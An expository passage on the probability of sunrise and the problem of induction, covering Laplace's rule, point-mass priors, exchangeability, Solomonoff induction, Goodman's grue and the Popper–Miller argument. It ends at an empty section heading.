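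Once the record is long, the first three people hardly disagree about tomorrow, but they still disagree about long runs of future sunrises. The probability that a record of n days will be followed by another n sunrises is about 0.71 with the Jeffreys prior and about one half with the uniform prior. After 5,000 years of sunrises, the pessimist is only mildly inclined to expect one tomorrow. This is consistent with the laws of probability, and however long the record, a more extreme pessimist could still expect darkness.

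Under the priors in the table, the probability of the next sunrise never reaches 1, but under some other priors it does. Someone who starts out believing that the sun either always rises or never rises, and gives each possibility probability 1/2, becomes certain of tomorrow's sunrise after seeing one. Within the constant-chance model, the only way to reach certainty is to give no weight to chances strictly between 0 and 1, because any such weight survives every finite run of sunrises. But this person had ruled out, before seeing anything, every case in which a sun that rose today might fail to rise tomorrow.

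Statisticians have not agreed on which prior to use when information is lacking. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, quote the statistician Bradley Efron, who in 2013 called this "the most important unresolved problem in statistical inference". They note that Jeffreys-type priors are now common in applications, but that the meaning of the resulting probabilities remains unclear.

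### Sharks, flags and Arabic

Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/3 after one success in one trial, which Victorian critics found absurd. The English logician William Stanley Jevons accepted it. In his example, someone sees a shark for the first time and notices a pilot fish swimming with it. Jevons put the chance that the next shark would also have one at 2/3. John Venn, who wrote *The Logic of Chance*, replied by asking which features of the event were supposed to recur, such as whether the fish had to swim in front and at the same distance, and whether the latitude and season mattered. Augustus De Morgan, Jevons's teacher, had similarly argued that someone who has seen ten ships pass with flags should give odds of 11 to 1 that the next will carry one. Venn asked why De Morgan did not also specify the flags' size and shape.

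This objection is more serious than a complaint about vagueness. Suppose the pilot fish was exactly one yard ahead of the shark. The rule gives a probability of 2/3 that the next shark will be accompanied by a pilot fish, and also 2/3 that it will be accompanied by a pilot fish one yard ahead. If both are right, the probability that the next shark has a pilot fish at some other distance is 0, which nobody believes. So the rule cannot hold for every description of what happened, and it gives no way to choose among them. Setting the first observation aside, as Price did, helps a little. Stigler points out that Jevons's first edition gave odds of 1 to 1 after one shark, which is what the rule gives if the first shark doesn't count. But the same problem arises with the second shark.

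The economist John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote a treatise on probability, criticized the idea of starting from ignorance. A uniform prior gives the first sunrise a probability of 1/2, in line with the principle of indifference, which treats alternatives as equally probable when we have no reason to favor one. Jevons had applied the principle to the statement "a platythliptic coefficient is positive", which he thought had probability 1/2 for anyone who didn't know the adjective. Zabell reports that Keynes asked whether Jevons would also say that, for people who know no Arabic, every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true. Jevons could not consistently say so, because three Arabic statements might be mutually exclusive, and then they could not each have probability 1/2.

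De Morgan defended the rule as a minimum. He held that it gives the expectation that repetition alone supports, and that other knowledge can only raise it. That fits the sun well enough, but it fails for a carton of milk that has been fresh on each of the last ten mornings. The rule gives a probability of 11/12 that the milk will be fresh tomorrow, and a higher figure each day it lasts, while anyone who knows that milk spoils becomes less confident. Venn made the same general point, that past occurrence is sometimes a reason to expect the opposite. One can fairly reply that the milk drinker isn't ignorant, as the rule assumes, but then a person has to know a good deal before she can tell whether the rule applies.

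### Exchangeability

Bruno de Finetti found a tidier way to state what the rule assumes. He thought probabilities were degrees of belief, and that it made no sense to have a degree of belief about the sun's unknown "real" probability of rising. He asked instead what a person must believe about sequences of mornings.

The person in Hume's section gave each of the eight possible sequences of three mornings a probability of 1/8 and never learned anything. Suppose another person thinks the total number of sunrises is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and divides each total's 1/4 evenly among the sequences that have it. Only one sequence has three sunrises, so it gets the whole 1/4. Three sequences have two sunrises, so each gets 1/12. After she sees the sun rise on the first two mornings, only two sequences remain possible, one with a third sunrise (1/4) and one without (1/12). The third sunrise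 is three times as likely as its absence, so its probability is 3/4. Laplace's rule gives the same value for n = 2, but this calculation doesn't use θ.

Bayes defended the uniform prior in much this way, saying that if we know nothing about an event, we have no reason to expect one number of successes rather than another. But someone else may see no reason to expect one *sequence* of successes and failures rather than another, and her probability for the next success will stay at 1/2 whatever she observes. Both are following the principle of indifference. Zabell concludes that the only satisfactory version of the principle is that alternatives are equally probable when we judge them to be so, which means the principle can't support that judgment.

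Neither person's probabilities depend on the order of the outcomes, so each gives "sunrise, sunrise, none" the same probability as "none, sunrise, sunrise". De Finetti called such beliefs exchangeable. He proved that if a person's beliefs are exchangeable for sequences of every length, her probabilities are exactly those of someone who thinks there is an unknown constant chance θ of sunrise and has a prior over its values. She need not believe that any such chance exists. The theorem also covers the person stuck at 1/2, whose probabilities correspond to a prior entirely on θ = 1/2.

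Laplace's rule also holds for a limited number of days. Someone who considers only N mornings can treat them as N balls in an urn, an unknown number of them marked "sunrise", drawn at random without replacement. The English philosopher C. D. Broad showed in 1918 that, if every possible mixture is equally likely, the chance of another success after n successes and no failures is (n+1)/(n+2), whatever the size of the urn. Two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had found the same result in 1799. Zabell explains why the urn gives the same answer as Laplace's unknown chance by using exchangeability, which means that the order of the results does not affect their probability. Both models have this property and make every total number of sunrises equally likely, so they assign the same probability to every possible sequence of N mornings.

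De Finetti's theorem answers the objection that "the unknown probability of a sunrise" is a meaningless phrase. It mostly clarifies Hume's problem rather than solving it. A person with exchangeable beliefs treats tomorrow as interchangeable with any morning in the record, which restates the uniformity principle as a pattern in that person's present opinions. This version is much more precise than Hume's, and it separates two things he did not distinguish. Exchangeability lets the past bear on the future through θ, and the prior over θ determines how much, if at all.

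The theorem shows what follows if our beliefs are exchangeable, but it gives no reason to have such beliefs. Most people's beliefs about the sun are not exchangeable. They expect a destroyed sun to stay destroyed, so they think "sunrise, none, sunrise" much less probable than "sunrise, sunrise, none". Someone convinced that the sun will rise every morning until midnight tonight and never again does not have exchangeable beliefs either. Yet his beliefs obey every law of probability, and the whole record of past sunrises is just what he expected.

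## The probability of every sunrise

On Laplace's assumptions, someone who has seen n sunrises should give m more in a row a probability of (n+1)/(n+m+1). After Laplace's 1,826,213 sunrises, a further billion have a probability of about 0.002, and a further trillion about two in a million. The probability approaches 0 as m grows. G, the claim that the run never ends, can be no more probable than any finite run, so its probability is 0, however many sunrises have been seen.

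Philosophers usually credit this result to C. D. Broad, although Broad (1918) calculated it for a finite case in *On the Relation Between Induction and Probability*. He considered a bag of N counters, with every mixture of colors equally likely. After n draws, all white, the probability that the next counter is white doesn't depend on N, but the probability that all N are white is (n+1)/(N+1). Suppose the bag holds five billion years of mornings and we have drawn 5,000 years of them, all with sunrises. The probability that every other morning has one is about one in a million. As N grows without limit, this probability approaches 0.

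Broad thought the comparison with a bag was too favourable to induction, because a hand can reach any counter but nobody can observe a future morning. If future mornings are like counters behind a partition in the bag, the counters in front of it give no information about them, and the probability of a sunrise tomorrow returns to 1/2. He thought that only the laws of probability could answer Hume, and then doubted whether they were enough.

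Some people accepted the zero probability, including De Morgan, whom Zabell quotes as holding in 1838 that experience can make only "a definite and limited continuance" of things highly probable. But Jeffreys called the result "preposterous", since it means we could never be reasonably sure that apple trees will always bear apples. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) reprints the recollection in which he said this.

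### Why the Beta priors all give 0

Changing the uniform prior to another member of the Beta family does not help. With a Beta(a,b) prior, where a and b are above 0, the probability of m further sunrises after n is

(n+a)/(n+a+b) × (n+a+1)/(n+a+b+1) × … × (n+a+m−1)/(n+a+b+m−1).

Each factor falls short of 1 by b divided by its denominator. The denominators grow by only 1 a day, so the sum of the shortfalls grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, and the product goes to 0. With a smaller b, the probability of an unbroken run falls more slowly but still goes to 0. With b = 0.01, it does not drop to one half until the run is about 10³⁰ times as long as the record.

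The reason is the prior. A Beta prior is a smooth curve, and the probability that θ lies in some interval is the area under the curve there. A single point has no area, so θ = 1 had probability 0 before anyone saw a sunrise, and it stays at 0 because Bayes's rule can only multiply it. Zabell points out that this prior is the opposite of open-minded about the sun, though it may look open-minded, because someone who gives G probability 0 is certain that the sun will fail one day. De Morgan's position is therefore consistent, but it comes from his prior rather than from the sunrises.

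### Carnap and Popper

Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher who wanted to make inductive probability a branch of logic, ended up with the same zero. His system of the early 1950s did not begin with a prior over θ. It began with conditions on predictions, as the English logician W. E. Johnson's had in the 1920s. The main condition is that the probability of seeing some kind of thing next depends only on how many things we have seen and how many were of that kind. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain that for three or more kinds of outcome, this condition and exchangeability lead either to predictions that ignore the past or to

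(nⱼ + kⱼ)/(n + k),

where n is the number of observations, nⱼ the number of kind j, and k the sum of the positive constants kⱼ. This is the Beta formula extended to more than two outcomes, and its shortfalls also have an infinite sum. Carnap did not think this was a disaster. An engineer who builds a bridge, he argued, needs the laws of mechanics to hold for that bridge, and can do without a high probability that they hold everywhere and always.

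Karl Popper argued that the probability of any law must be 0 in an infinite universe, whatever system one uses. The law that the sun rises every day, for example, is equivalent to an endless list of claims that it rises on day 1, on day 2, and so on. Popper said that before we have any evidence, we should treat these claims as independent, because a connection between days would be a fact about nature rather than logic. Each claim has a probability below 1, and the product of endlessly many such probabilities is 0. According to *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, he concluded that a Bayesian account of how evidence confirms laws fails from the outset.

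The last step of the argument is not valid as it stands because, as Whiting (2014) notes in *Applying Popper's Probability*, an endless product of numbers below 1 can be above 0. Multiplying 1 − 1/k² for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on gives 3/4, then 2/3, then 5/8, and the products approach 1/2. Popper could answer that, before any evidence, every day should have the same probability, in which case the product is 0.

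The assumption of independence is the weaker point. If the days are independent, a million sunrises are no evidence about the next one. Popper accepted this because he thought science tests laws without making them probable. Colin Howson argued against him in 1973 that laws need not have probability zero, and *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws* also disputes two of the argument's three assumptions. Popper seems right that logic does not connect one morning with another, but it doesn't make them independent either, and a person can treat them as connected without breaking any law of probability. So the argument shows at most that logic does not require a positive probability for G.

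### Giving G half the prior

If the zero comes from the prior, the obvious repair is to change the prior. The mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed this in papers published between 1919 and 1923. They gave a law a positive starting probability that did not shrink as the number of cases grew. Etz and Wagenmakers trace the first concrete version to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, whose 1932 paper combined a lump of probability at one value of θ with a smooth curve over the rest. Jeffreys made this kind of prior, called a point-mass prior, the basis of his significance tests, which he set out most fully in his *Theory of Probability* (1939).

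Haldane took his first example from genetics. The primrose *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in about 11 cases out of 12. When they do, θ, the expected proportion of offspring with new combinations of the two traits, is exactly 1/2. If the genes share a chromosome, θ can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Haldane could therefore justify putting a lump of prior probability of 11/12 at θ = 1/2 by counting the chromosomes. He then supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings showed new combinations, which lowered the probability that the genes lay on different chromosomes from 0.92 to 0.028.

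For the sun there is nothing to count, and the usual choice is 1/2. The calculation runs as follows.

1. Give θ = 1, and so G, a prior of 1/2. Spread the other 1/2 evenly over the values of θ between 0 and 1.
2. If G is true, n sunrises in n days have probability 1. If G is false, they have probability ∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1/(n+1).
3. By Bayes's rule, P(G | n sunrises) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n+1)) = (n+1)/(n+2).
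4. For the next day there are two cases. With probability (n+1)/(n+2), G is true and a sunrise is certain. With probability 1/(n+2), G is false, and Laplace's rule gives a sunrise probability (n+1)/(n+2). Adding the two cases gives (n+1)(n+3)/(n+2)².

Haldane's formula for the probability of G is the same as Laplace's formula for the next sunrise. After ten sunrises, Laplace's assumptions give a probability of 11/12 for the eleventh and 0 for G, while Haldane's prior gives 143/144 for the eleventh and 11/12 for G. The abstract of the paper by Wagenmakers and colleagues attaches the next-day formula to G, but their derivation correctly assigns it to the next sunrise. The two methods differ more over long runs. After ten sunrises, the probability of eleven more in a row is 1/2 on Laplace's assumptions and 23/24 on Haldane's.

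The next-day formula equals 1 − 1/(n+2)². Multiplying these probabilities from n = 0 onward gives Whiting's product, which converges to 1/2, the prior for G. So Popper's endless list of claims can have a positive probability if each sunrise makes the next one sufficiently more probable. Haldane's rule does this and Laplace's doesn't, because Haldane's shortfalls from 1 shrink roughly as 1/n² and add up to a finite total.

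One of Haldane's examples of a probable law was that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. He wrote that there were good but inconclusive reasons to believe this, because none had been found in very large samples. The journal received his paper on 19 November 1931, and within weeks Harold Urey and his colleagues had identified deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2.01. Roughly one hydrogen atom in 6,000 is deuterium, so the large samples had contained it undetected.

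The repair also needs θ to be a daily chance. Lee defines θ as the long-run frequency of sunrises, which makes θ = 1 weaker than G. Wagenmakers and colleagues give sequences that show the difference. If the sun failed to rise on every prime-numbered day and no others, it would fail infinitely often, but the long-run frequency of sunrises would still be 1, because primes become rarer as numbers get larger.

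### How small a prior is enough

Many people would think 1/2 far too generous to G. For any prior p, the same calculation gives

P(G | n sunrises) = p(n+1) / (p(n+1) + 1 − p).

G reaches even odds after about 1/p sunrises. The table uses Lee's record of 2,190,000 days, about 6,000 years.

| Prior for G | Sunrises needed to reach even odds on G | Probability of G after 2,190,000 | Odds on the next sunrise |
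|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | none | 0.9999995 | 4.8 trillion to 1 |
| 1 in a thousand | about 1,000 | 0.9995 | 4.8 billion to 1 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 million | 0.69 | 7 million to 1 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 billion | 0.002 | 2.2 million to 1 |
| 0 | no number is enough | 0 | 2.2 million to 1 |

So two people who begin with 1/2 and one in a thousand now agree about G to within a twentieth of a percent. Those who begin at one in a million and one in a billion still disagree badly. They would agree eventually, but the second would need millions of years of sunrises to get there. Haldane had seen that the probability tends to 1 however small the prior is. (His formula for the chance of a failure on the next day contains a slip. Even for someone certain of G it gives a chance above 0, and Wagenmakers and colleagues correct it.)

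The speed also depends on what a person expects if G is false. The uniform prior gives much of its probability to suns that rise on, say, a third or half of days, and a week of sunrises nearly eliminates these. A more sensible doubter thinks that if the sun can fail, it does so about once in a million days. Wagenmakers and colleagues represent such doubters with a Beta(α,1) prior for the case where G is false. The record then multiplies the odds on G by n/α + 1. If α is one million, 2,190,000 sunrises multiply the odds by only 3.19, which raises a prior of 1/2 to 0.76. The record is therefore rather weak evidence against a sun that almost never fails.

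### Any positive prior makes the next case nearly certain

The effect on next-case predictions is much more robust, and its proof does not need the constant-chance model. Let q₁ be the probability a person gives to a sunrise on day 1, q₂ the probability she gives to one on day 2 after seeing the first, and so on. The probability of n sunrises in a row is the product of these. G implies all n of them, so they are at least as probable as G:

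q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ ≥ p.

Taking logarithms and changing the signs gives

ln(1/q₁) + ln(1/q₂) + … + ln(1/qₙ) ≤ ln(1/p).

Each term on the left measures how far one prediction fell short of certainty. The term is 0 for a prediction of 1, about 0.01005 for a prediction of 0.99, and 0.693 for a prediction of 1/2. The terms add up to at most ln(1/p), however many days the run lasts. With p = 1/2 the limit is 0.693, which is enough for 68 predictions at 0.99 but not 69. So if the sun keeps rising, a person who began with even odds on G can give the next sunrise a probability of 0.99 or less on at most 68 days. With a prior of one in a million, she can do so on at most 1,374 days, and she can give a probability of 1/2 or less on at most 19.

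This strong result requires only that she have a positive credence in G and that her probabilities obey the usual laws. But it limits the number of doubtful days, not when they occur. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to G and 1/2 to the hypothesis that the sun rises for 2,190,000 days and then fails. She is certain of every sunrise in the record, but her probability for the next day is 1/2. All her doubt falls on that day, and the proof does not rule out that it is today.

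Jeffreys had reached a similar conclusion from a formula that Broad also gives. Because G implies each sunrise, its posterior is its prior divided by q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. If the prior were above 0 and the q's stayed well below 1, the divisor would shrink toward 0 and the posterior would pass 1, which is impossible. So either the prior is 0 or the q's approach 1. Popper held that the prior is 0, because for any day there is also a law that fits the whole record and forbids a sunrise on that day. He thought the same reasoning would then make both the sunrise and its absence nearly certain. Whiting answers that each is nearly certain only given a different law. One can add that laws which predict a first failure on different days exclude one another. Their priors total at most 1, so nearly all of them must be tiny, and a law with a tiny prior allows many low q's before its posterior would pass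 1. How to divide the prior among such rivals is a harder question, which Nelson Goodman made famous.

### Cromwell's rule

No run of sunrises raises the probability of G to 1, just as no run of heads made it certain that the coin was two-headed. In the model above, the probability that G is false after n sunrises is (1−p)/(np+1). The denominator grows without limit but is always finite, so the fraction stays above 0 if p was below 1. With p = 1/2 and 2,190,000 sunrises, it is about one in 2.2 million.

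One could start with p = 1, but then the sunrises would have contributed nothing to the certainty. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice never to assign a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic leaves open. He took it from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". People usually quote the rule against those who are certain that some law is true, but it applies equally to Laplace, whose uniform prior gave G a probability of 0.

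But nobody can follow the rule completely. At most ten values of θ can each have a prior of 1/10 or more, and at most a thousand can each have 1/1,000 or more. Continuing this way would list every value with a positive prior, but there are more values between 0 and 1 than even an infinite list can hold, so most of them must get 0. Jeffreys's prior gives a positive probability to θ = 1 but none to, for example, θ = 0.7 exactly. This seems reasonable for the sun, but it is a judgment about which hypotheses to take seriously.

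### Priors for many laws at once

Other laws besides G might be true. Wrinch and Jeffreys suggested listing the possible laws from simplest to most complex and giving them shrinking priors that add up to 1, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Popper objected that simpler laws are often special cases of more complex ones. A circle is a kind of ellipse, so "planets move in circles" cannot be more probable than "planets move in ellipses". That is true, but the list can contain "circles" and "ellipses that are not circles" as separate entries, and the laws of probability allow the first to have the larger prior.

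In the 1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka changed Carnap's framework so that laws could have a probability above zero. He relaxed the condition on predictions so that they could also depend on how many kinds of thing had turned up so far. As Wagenmakers and colleagues describe them, the resulting priors put some probability on there being only one kind of thing, some on there being only two, and so on.

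Suppose mornings come in three kinds: clear sunrise, cloudy sunrise and no sunrise. There are seven possible answers to the question of which kinds ever occur. Give each answer a probability of 1/7, and treat all proportions within an answer as equally likely. After a week of clear mornings, "only clear" is the most probable answer. The first cloudy morning reduces its probability to 0, but "only clear and cloudy" is still possible, and it also implies a sunrise every day. After ten mornings that include both kinds, the probability of "only clear and cloudy" is 12/14, or about 0.86. So in Hintikka's system, a weaker law can still be probable after a stronger one fails. In Carnap's system, both laws always have probability 0.

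Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, finds another way to give an endless uniform run a probability above 0. Holm keeps Carnap's framework but adds a rule for correcting the inductive method itself as evidence comes in.

Hintikka's laws concern only which kinds of thing exist. A rule like "the sun fails on every seventh day" depends on the order of events, and his system gives it no special weight. In the early 1960s, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a far more inclusive prior. A record of mornings can be written as a string of 1s (sunrise) and 0s (no sunrise). A general-purpose computer then runs a program whose bits are chosen by tossing a fair coin, and the prior probability of a record is the probability that the computer's output begins with it. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so records that short programs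 can produce get a high probability, and every pattern that any program can generate gets a probability above zero.

An endless string of 1s needs only a short program. If that program is 20 bits long, G starts with a prior of at least about one in a million. By the argument about logarithms, during an unbroken run Solomonoff's method can then give the next sunrise a probability of 1/2 or less on at most 20 days, and 0.99 or less on at most 1,379. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who developed the theory from 2000 onward, argued that it solves the problem of zero priors. G begins above 0, and its probability approaches 1 as the run continues. Unlike Jeffreys, Solomonoff did not have to single out θ = 1 by hand.

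People can only approximate the prior, because no general method can identify the programs that will run forever without producing any more output. A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the computer. Switching to another general-purpose computer changes every prior probability by at most a fixed factor, but that factor can be arbitrarily large, depending on the computers chosen.

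Costa objects that Jeffreys's point mass "solves the arithmetic but not the logic", because no data could have justified putting half of his prior on G. The same objection applies to Hintikka's choice of weights and Solomonoff's choice of computer. Zabell rightly replies that a prior of 0 is no more neutral than a prior of 1/2, so Laplace's zero was not the cautious choice. But this does not answer Hume's question. Broad (1920) held in *The Relation Between Induction and Probability* that without some further truth about nature, induction might be only "a guessing game in which we have so far had surprising luck".

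In Solomonoff's theory, that further truth would have to be that nature favors patterns that short programs can produce on our computers. Someone could design a general-purpose computer on which a one-bit program prints a sunrise for every morning up to today and none afterward, while the shortest program that prints sunrises forever is a billion bits long. A person who applied the theory using that computer would expect no sunrise tomorrow, and the theory gives her no reason to use ours instead.

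## Rival regularities that fit the same record

Rival regularities like "the sun rises until tonight" can also be stated in ordinary language, without a specially built computer. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with emeralds in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman defined a new word, "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. So every emerald examined so far is also grue. If the record supports "all emeralds are green", it seems to support "all emeralds are grue" equally, yet a grue emerald first examined after the date is blue. No emerald has to change color for all emeralds to be grue, as *Goodman's original definition of grue* points out. The green ones would all be first examined before the date and the blue ones after it.

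The same can be done with mornings. A morning is "lit" if the sun rises and "dark" if it doesn't. It is "lark" if it comes before 1 January 2100 and is lit, or comes on or after that date and is dark, and "dit" otherwise. Every morning on record has been both lit and lark. G is the claim that every morning is lit. The rival claim L, that every morning is lark, implies that the sun rises daily until the end of 2099 and never again. Moving the date from 2100 to midnight tonight gives a rival that also fits the whole record but implies that the sun won't rise tomorrow.

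People do not treat every pattern as a guide to new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* compares two examples. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that the other men there are too. The two generalizations have the same grammatical form, so something else must distinguish them. Goodman called the problem of finding what that is the new riddle of induction.

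### Words without dates, and simplicity

Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1947 that inductions should use only words whose definitions mention no particular time or place, which would exclude "lark" but allow "lit." Goodman answered that whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words a language starts with. If people grew up with "lark" and "dit" as their basic words, we would have to explain to them that a morning is lit if it comes before 2100 and is lark, or comes later and is dit. For them, the definition of "lit" would mention a date, while "lark" would need no definition.

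Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, replies that this symmetry holds only in contrived cases. On lit mornings shadows appear, the air warms and solar panels produce current. To keep the symmetry, the lark-speakers also need words for shadows, warmth and current that switch in 2100. If they leave any of these terms unswitched, that term distinguishes lit mornings from lark ones, and a theory of induction can use the difference. If they switch every term in science, their description matches ours sentence for sentence, and Norton thinks we should suspect that they are describing the same world in another notation.

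This is a good answer to the claim that no theory of induction could tell "lit" from "lark", but it doesn't show that the sun will rise in 2100. Every shadow and solar panel observed so far was also observed before 2100, so the record fits "until 2100" just as well. Norton doesn't solve that difficulty, which he treats as part of the old problem of induction. He notes that Jevons had already collected number patterns in 1874 that hold for a long stretch and then break.

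Simplicity, the other obvious reason to prefer G, depends on the language in which the laws are stated. "The sun rises every day" is shorter than "the sun rises every day until the end of 2099 and never again", but a lark-speaker can state L as "every morning is lark" and needs a date to state G. Counting the times nature changes its behavior has the same problem. We count none for G and one for L, while a lark-speaker counts one for G, from lark to dit mornings in 2100, and none for L. Even if everyone agreed on a measure, we would still need a reason to think that simpler laws are more likely to be true. The past success of simple laws doesn't settle this, because that record also ends today.

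Goodman's own solution relies on how people have used the words. They have made many predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses have equally good records, he held, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. Entrenchment measures how often people have used a word, not how often its predictions succeeded, since anyone who had been predicting lark mornings would also have been right every time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the solution resembles Hume's appeal to custom. It describes how people choose between G and L but does not assure us that they choose correctly.

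### Evidence that leaves the odds unchanged

Bayes's rule makes the difficulty exact. Suppose two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, both imply the evidence E. Then P(E | H₁) and P(E | H₂) are both 1, and

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(E)] / [P(H₂) / P(E)] = P(H₁) / P(H₂).

Each sunrise before 2100 raises the probabilities of G and L by the same factor, so no number of these sunrises can change the odds between them.

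Suppose someone gives G a prior of 0.1 and L a prior of 0.001, and spreads the rest over Laplace's unknown chances. After a thousand sunrises, G has a probability of 0.981 and L of 0.0098. After a million, G has 0.990 and L has 0.0099. G stays a hundred times as probable as L until 2100, so its probability cannot rise above 100/101 before then. A sunrise on 1 January 2100 would refute L, but there is another rival for every later date. The priors of all these rivals add up to at most 1, so the total prior of those not yet refuted shrinks toward 0 in an endless run of sunrises. The probability of G therefore still approaches 1, as Haldane found, but how quickly depends on how the prior was spread over future dates.

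Karl Popper illustrated the result with swans. *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (Masrani, 2021) gives a version in which the rivals are "all swans are white" and "all swans are violet except in Austria, where they are white", and the observers have looked only in Austria. Popper called the result "shattering" because favorable evidence does not change our prior ranking of hypotheses.

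Masrani concludes that probabilistic induction is impossible, and argues that a critic must either deny that the hypotheses are general laws or make the absurd claim that they don't imply the evidence. But some general laws don't imply the evidence. For example, the law "every swan has a nine in ten chance of being white" gives twenty white swans in a row a probability of about 0.12. Seeing twenty white swans therefore multiplies the odds on "all swans are white" against this law by about eight. Evidence can favour some hypotheses over others, and it counts against most of them. Popper's result covers only hypotheses that fit the record equally well, and their relative probabilities depend entirely on the priors.

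It also lasts only as long as the observers stay in Austria. Martin and colleagues describe a more serious example from Popper, Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity on the evidence available in 1917. He thought that evidence fitted both equally well, though it already favoured Einstein, whose theory had explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit in 1915. The theories also disagreed about the bending of starlight, which astronomers measured during the eclipse of 1919. Observers can test the swan hypotheses by travelling to Germany, but the only way to test G against L directly is to wait until 2100.

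### An observer who never learns

The ratio result also explains why someone who gives every sequence of mornings the same prior stays at 1/2 for the next sunrise, whatever she has seen. After a thousand sunrises, two sequences of 1,001 mornings remain, one ending with a sunrise and one without. Both imply the whole record, so their odds are still 1 to 1.

Her credences are coherent, so a bookmaker can't sell her a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, as he could if they were incoherent. If she had bet a dollar at even odds against each of those thousand sunrises, she would have lost a thousand dollars, and she would call this bad luck with no bearing on tomorrow's bet. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996, are the corresponding result in machine learning: no method of prediction does better than any other when performance is averaged equally over every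 way the unseen cases could turn out.

### Popper and Miller's proof

Popper wanted a stronger result, that evidence never gives a hypothesis any inductive support, whatever its prior probability. Popper and Miller (1983) offered a two-page proof in *Nature*, titled *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*.

1. Let the support that E gives to H be the change in probability, s(H | E) = P(H | E) − P(H).
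2. H is equivalent to two claims taken together, "H or E" and "H or not E". If E is true, the claim "H or not E" requires H. If E is false, the claim "H or E" requires it.
3. The support splits in the same way:

   s(H | E) = s(H or E | E) + s(H or not E | E).

4. The term for "H or E" equals 1 − P(H or E), which is never negative. The term for "H or not E" equals −(1 − P(E)) × (1 − P(H | E)), which is never positive.
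5. "H or E" follows from E by logic alone, while "H or not E" is the part of H that goes beyond E. So evidence supports only what it already implies, and it counts against the rest.

In the example of the box of ten coins, H is the hypothesis that you drew the two-headed coin, with a prior of 0.1, and E is that the first toss lands heads, with a probability of 0.55. Heads raises the probability of H to about 0.182, a gain of 0.082. Since a two-headed coin always lands heads, "H or E" is equivalent to E, so its probability rises from 0.55 to 1, a gain of 0.45. The probability of "H or not E" falls from 0.55 to 0.182, a loss of 0.368. These two changes add up to 0.082, as the formula requires. Popper and Miller conclude that the whole gain is deductive and that the inductive part is negative.

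The arithmetic is right, and the dispute is over step 5. I. J. Good, Richard Jeffrey and Isaac Levi responded in *Nature* in 1984. According to Eells (1988), *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, Jeffrey denied that "H or not E" is the part of H that goes beyond E, while Levi tried to improve the argument. Michael Redhead published a different objection in 1985, Donald Gillies defended the proof against it, and Good then took Redhead's side.

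Most critics came to share Jeffrey's denial, and the sunrise example shows why. Let H be G, and let E be a sunrise on day 1. G implies a sunrise on day 2, which goes beyond E. But "G or not E" doesn't imply a sunrise on day 2, because if the sun had not risen on day 1, "G or not E" would be true whatever happened on day 2. Only the two parts of G together imply the second sunrise, so neither part contains it. Yet on Laplace's assumptions, a sunrise on day 1 raises the probability of one on day 2 from 1/2 to 2/3, which looks like inductive support for something the evidence does not imply.

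Popper and Miller knew of such examples. *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* reports that in 1987 they granted the facts but objected that the two claims still have some logical overlap, since "a sunrise on day 1 or a sunrise on day 2" follows from each. But nearly any two claims overlap in this way, so a claim's overlap with the evidence is no reason to call the evidence's support for it deductive.

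Good complained in 1990 that the method finds a supported part in every hypothesis, even one that the evidence refutes. If the toss lands tails, the coin can't be two-headed, but the probability of "two-headed or tails" rises from 0.55 to 1. A refuted theory can have parts worth keeping, so finding a supported part in one is reasonable, but it would be absurd to call this rise deductive support for the two-headed hypothesis.

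Ellery Eells raised a separate problem, using two people who assign different priors to the same claims.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for H and E both true | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Prior for H true, E false | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Prior for H false, E true | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prior for both false | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Change in H after E | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 0.6 |
| Change in "H or E" | 0.7 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
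| Change in "H or not E" | 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 0.6 |

Both people have the same logical relations between H and E and the same drop in the probability of "H or not E", yet E supports H for one of them and counts against it for the other. The difference must come from "H or E", the part whose support is supposed to be purely deductive. Eells concludes that logic guarantees only that the probability of "H or E" ends at 1. How far it had to rise depends on the person's prior, and that is a matter of learning from experience.

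Eells's objection seems decisive against the label "purely deductive". Whichever labels one prefers, the proof changes no posterior, including the high ones that G gets from Haldane's prior. Martin and colleagues still take the proof as a reason to measure support by possibility instead of probability.

### Popper's alternative

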